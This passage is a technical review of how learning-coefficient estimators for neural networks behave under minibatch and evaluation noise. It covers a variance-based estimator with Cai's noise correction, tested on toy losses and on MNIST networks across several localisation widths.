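With σ² = 0.001, the reference error would fall to about 23. But near a regular minimum, label noise would cause only 0.29 times as much bias as discretisation, compared with 145 times at σ² = 1/2. Even this benchmark may therefore be an easy test of minibatch noise.

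The table summarises the settings.

| Test | Data points | Sampler's batch size | Step size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Lau, small ReLU network | 100 to 100,000 | 32 | 10⁻⁵ | Full-gradient sampling |
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 500 | 5×10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁸ | Smallest λ of any optimal parameter |
| Hitchcock and Hoogland, deep linear networks | 1,000,000 | 500 | Varied | Exact local λ |

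Furman and Lau kept the batch size at 32 while the dataset grew, and Hitchcock and Hoogland kept it at 500 while the step size changed, so neither study isolated the effect of batch size. Lau and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with different batch sizes, but those batch sizes were used in the training that produced w*, not in the sampler that estimated the learning coefficient. The full-gradient comparison was on the small ReLU network.

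Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in these networks is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of minima. The loss w⁴ has one such direction but a λ of 1/4, so the benchmark never includes flat-bottomed minima like this one.

### Rankings and trends

Many studies only need to know which of two coefficients is larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured how often each sampler ranked a pair of networks correctly. The RMSProp and Adam versions again did best over the widest range of step sizes in the larger networks. They also ranked networks well at step sizes too small to estimate the coefficients accurately, which makes sense if short runs underestimate all the coefficients by a similar fraction.

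This ranking task was fairly easy. Widths in the 10-million-parameter class ranged from 500 to 2,000, and λ grows roughly as the square of the width when the number of layers and the ratio of rank to width are fixed. Ranking the networks by size alone would therefore order many pairs correctly. Comparing checkpoints of one network is harder because their coefficients may differ by only a few per cent.

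Furman and Lau tested the estimate against a trend they could check independently. When a deep linear network starts training with very small weights, it learns maps of increasing rank one after another, and the loss falls in steps. A modified version of the estimate rose at each step, as expected. These changes were large enough to see in the loss, so the result supports using the estimate to detect large changes but provides little evidence about subtle ones.

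Hitchcock and Hoogland tested a more realistic model, tracking learning-coefficient estimates over training for attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) in a four-layer language model. They tried step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 3×10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 3×10⁻³. RMSProp gave similar curves across a wider range of these step sizes than SGLD, with fewer spikes in the recorded losses. The correct values are unknown, so this result shows that the estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate. A bias that varies little with step size would also give similar curves.

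### Using the variance of the loss

All these estimates depend on a reference loss. Imai proposed an alternative in *Estimating real log canonical thresholds* (2019) that does not need one. As Cai presents it, the estimator is

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)],

where the variance is over the tempered posterior. This works because the gamma distribution behind the usual estimator has a variance of λ as well as a mean of λ. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so the unknown minimum drops out. Imai proved that the estimator is consistent for exact posterior averages with β proportional to 1/log n.

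The variance is harder to estimate than the mean. For a gamma distribution with λ = 50, estimating the variance takes about 106 times as many independent samples to reach the same standard error. Gradient noise also distorts the variance more. In the quadratic model with noise ratio r, minibatch noise multiplies each direction's contribution to the variance by (1 + r)², compared with 1 + r for the mean, so the path error is about twice as large when r is small.

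Evaluation noise is a much bigger problem. By the law of total variance, the variance of the recorded minibatch losses is

Var[L_B(w)] = Var[L_n(w)] + E[Var(L_B(w) | w)].

The first term on the right comes from the chain's movement and is the one that belongs in the estimate. The second comes from measuring the loss on a random batch and would be there even if the chain never moved. Over a long run, this noise averages out of the mean loss, but the measured variance still converges to the sum of both terms.

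In the running example, with n = 100,000, b = 512 and single-example losses with a standard deviation of 0.5, evaluation noise adds about 37,000 to an estimate that should be 50. Subtracting the same examples' losses at w* would reduce this to about 1,700 in a regular model with 100 parameters, which is still far too much.

### Cai's correction

Cai measures the evaluation noise directly and subtracts it. At each recorded position w_m, the method works as follows:

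1. Draw N independent evaluation batches and compute the loss on each.
2. Store the mean of the N losses, and their sample variance s_m².
3. Move the chain using a separate gradient batch.

At the end of the run, the estimate is

(nβ)² [variance of the stored means − average of s_m²/N].

Averaging N losses divides the noise variance of a single loss by N, and s_m² is an unbiased estimate of that single-loss variance, so the subtraction removes the evaluation noise on average. With N = 2, the calculation is essentially the covariance between two readings of the loss along the chain. The chain's movement affects both readings, but their noise is independent.

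The estimate is exactly unbiased for the variance of the full-data loss over the positions the chain visited, even if the noise level varies between positions. This holds even if the chain has not converged, but only if the evaluation batches do not influence the chain's movement. The estimate can be negative when N is small, and replacing negative values with zero introduces an upward bias.

Cai first tested the correction on the losses u² and u²v², both of which have λ = 1/2. The chain used exact gradients, with nβ = 10,000. Each position had 64 loss readings, each with artificial noise of standard deviation 0.002. This noise should add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the uncorrected variance estimate. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

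| Estimator | Loss u² | Loss u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true minimum known | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| Average loss, lowest recorded loss as reference | 11.0 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
| Raw variance | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| Corrected variance | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |

The correction removed almost exactly the expected amount. For u², the estimate should be compared with 0.55 rather than 0.50, because the finite step size widens the chain's distribution. For u²v², an exact sampler with the same Gaussian factor would give about 0.42 because of the slow convergence described earlier.

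The average loss with the true minimum as its reference varied much less between runs than the corrected variance did. The correction is therefore most useful when there is no good reference loss.

With only two readings per position, the noise to be subtracted rose to 200, and the estimate for u²v² was 1.83 ± 1.20 after negative values were set to zero. The correction also does not fix errors from a poor sampler. With 64 readings but a step size ten times as large, the estimate was 3.07 ± 4.90, even though the gradients were exact.

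### Five networks on handwritten digits

Cai then trained five small fully connected networks on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each checkpoint, five chains started from the saved parameters. Each chain used nβ = 10,000, a step size of 10⁻⁵ in the convention used here, and gradient batches of 1,024 images. At every position, it also used 512 evaluation batches of 64 images. The table gives averages over the five networks.

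| Epoch | Raw variance | Removed by the correction | Corrected variance | Usual loss-average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 | −3,161 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 | 253 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 | 373 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the raw variance fell in all five networks while the corrected variance rose, so the raw variance gave the wrong direction of change. The raw variance fell because the evaluation noise fell by more than the corrected variance rose. Over the whole run, each network's corrected variance dropped by 86% to 88%, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28% to 39%.

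The usual loss-average estimate also rose between these epochs, but it had been rising before them, so it showed no turning point. It is large and negative at epoch 1 because the network is still far from a minimum and the chain moves to nearby points with lower loss. The variance estimate cannot be negative, but it is still unreliable when the network is far from a minimum. In the earlier example, where a constant slope gives a loss-average estimate of −75, the variance estimate is +75.

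At this dataset size, the correction also saves little computation. The evaluation batches contain 32,768 images per position, so computing the loss on all 60,000 training images would take less than twice as many evaluations and leave no evaluation noise to subtract. The method would save much more on a dataset of millions of examples. Using a single batch of 64 instead would add about 318,000 to an estimate of 180 at epoch 40.

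### Dependence on the localisation scale

The two estimators should agree if both measure λ. At epoch 100, the loss average gives 373 and the corrected variance gives 228, so at least one is far from λ. One likely reason is that the Gaussian factor confines the chain in many weakly curved directions. In a quadratic model, a direction that would contribute 1/2 to each estimate without this factor contributes c/2 to the loss average and c²/2 to the variance with it, where c < 1.

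The width of the Gaussian factor strongly affects the results. Cai sets the width to a multiple of the typical size of the network's weights and repeats the measurement with four multiples.

| Width multiple | Corrected, epoch 40 | Corrected, epoch 100 | Change in corrected | Change in raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.5 | 70.0 | +5.5 | −345.9 |
| 1 | 179.8 | 228.1 | +48.3 | −242.2 |
| 2 | 463.1 | 564.3 | +101.1 | −8.3 |
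| 4 | 840.3 | 893.8 | +53.4 | +76.1 |

Making the Gaussian eight times as wide raises the epoch-100 estimate from 70 to 894, so the absolute value depends mainly on the width the user chooses. The direction of the late change is more robust, since the corrected estimate rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. At the largest width, the raw variance also rose on average, so the correction no longer changed the conclusion.

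These chains were not very local. At a multiple of 1, they moved each weight by about its own typical size, so they ended up roughly as far from the trained parameters as those parameters are from zero. A chain that travels this far may reflect the broad shape of the loss more than the minimum where it began.

The rise after epoch 40 may also not come from curvature. Cai subtracted the part of each loss change predicted from the slope at the checkpoint and recalculated the corrected variance. The late change was then negative on average at all four widths. Cai therefore treats the measure as a diagnostic for a stated width, not as an estimate of λ.

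The correction does not remove the noise in the sampler's own gradients. At these settings, that noise adds about 0.24 to the variance estimate for each unit of tr Σ near a regular minimum, but Cai does not report tr Σ. The evaluation noise fell by almost half between epochs 40 and 100. If the gradient noise also fell, that would have lowered the estimate, so it could not explain the rise.

The neural-network evidence comes from one author, one architecture and one dataset. The five networks differ only in their random seeds. Their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable in this setting, but it doesn't establish that larger models or other tasks would have the same turning point.
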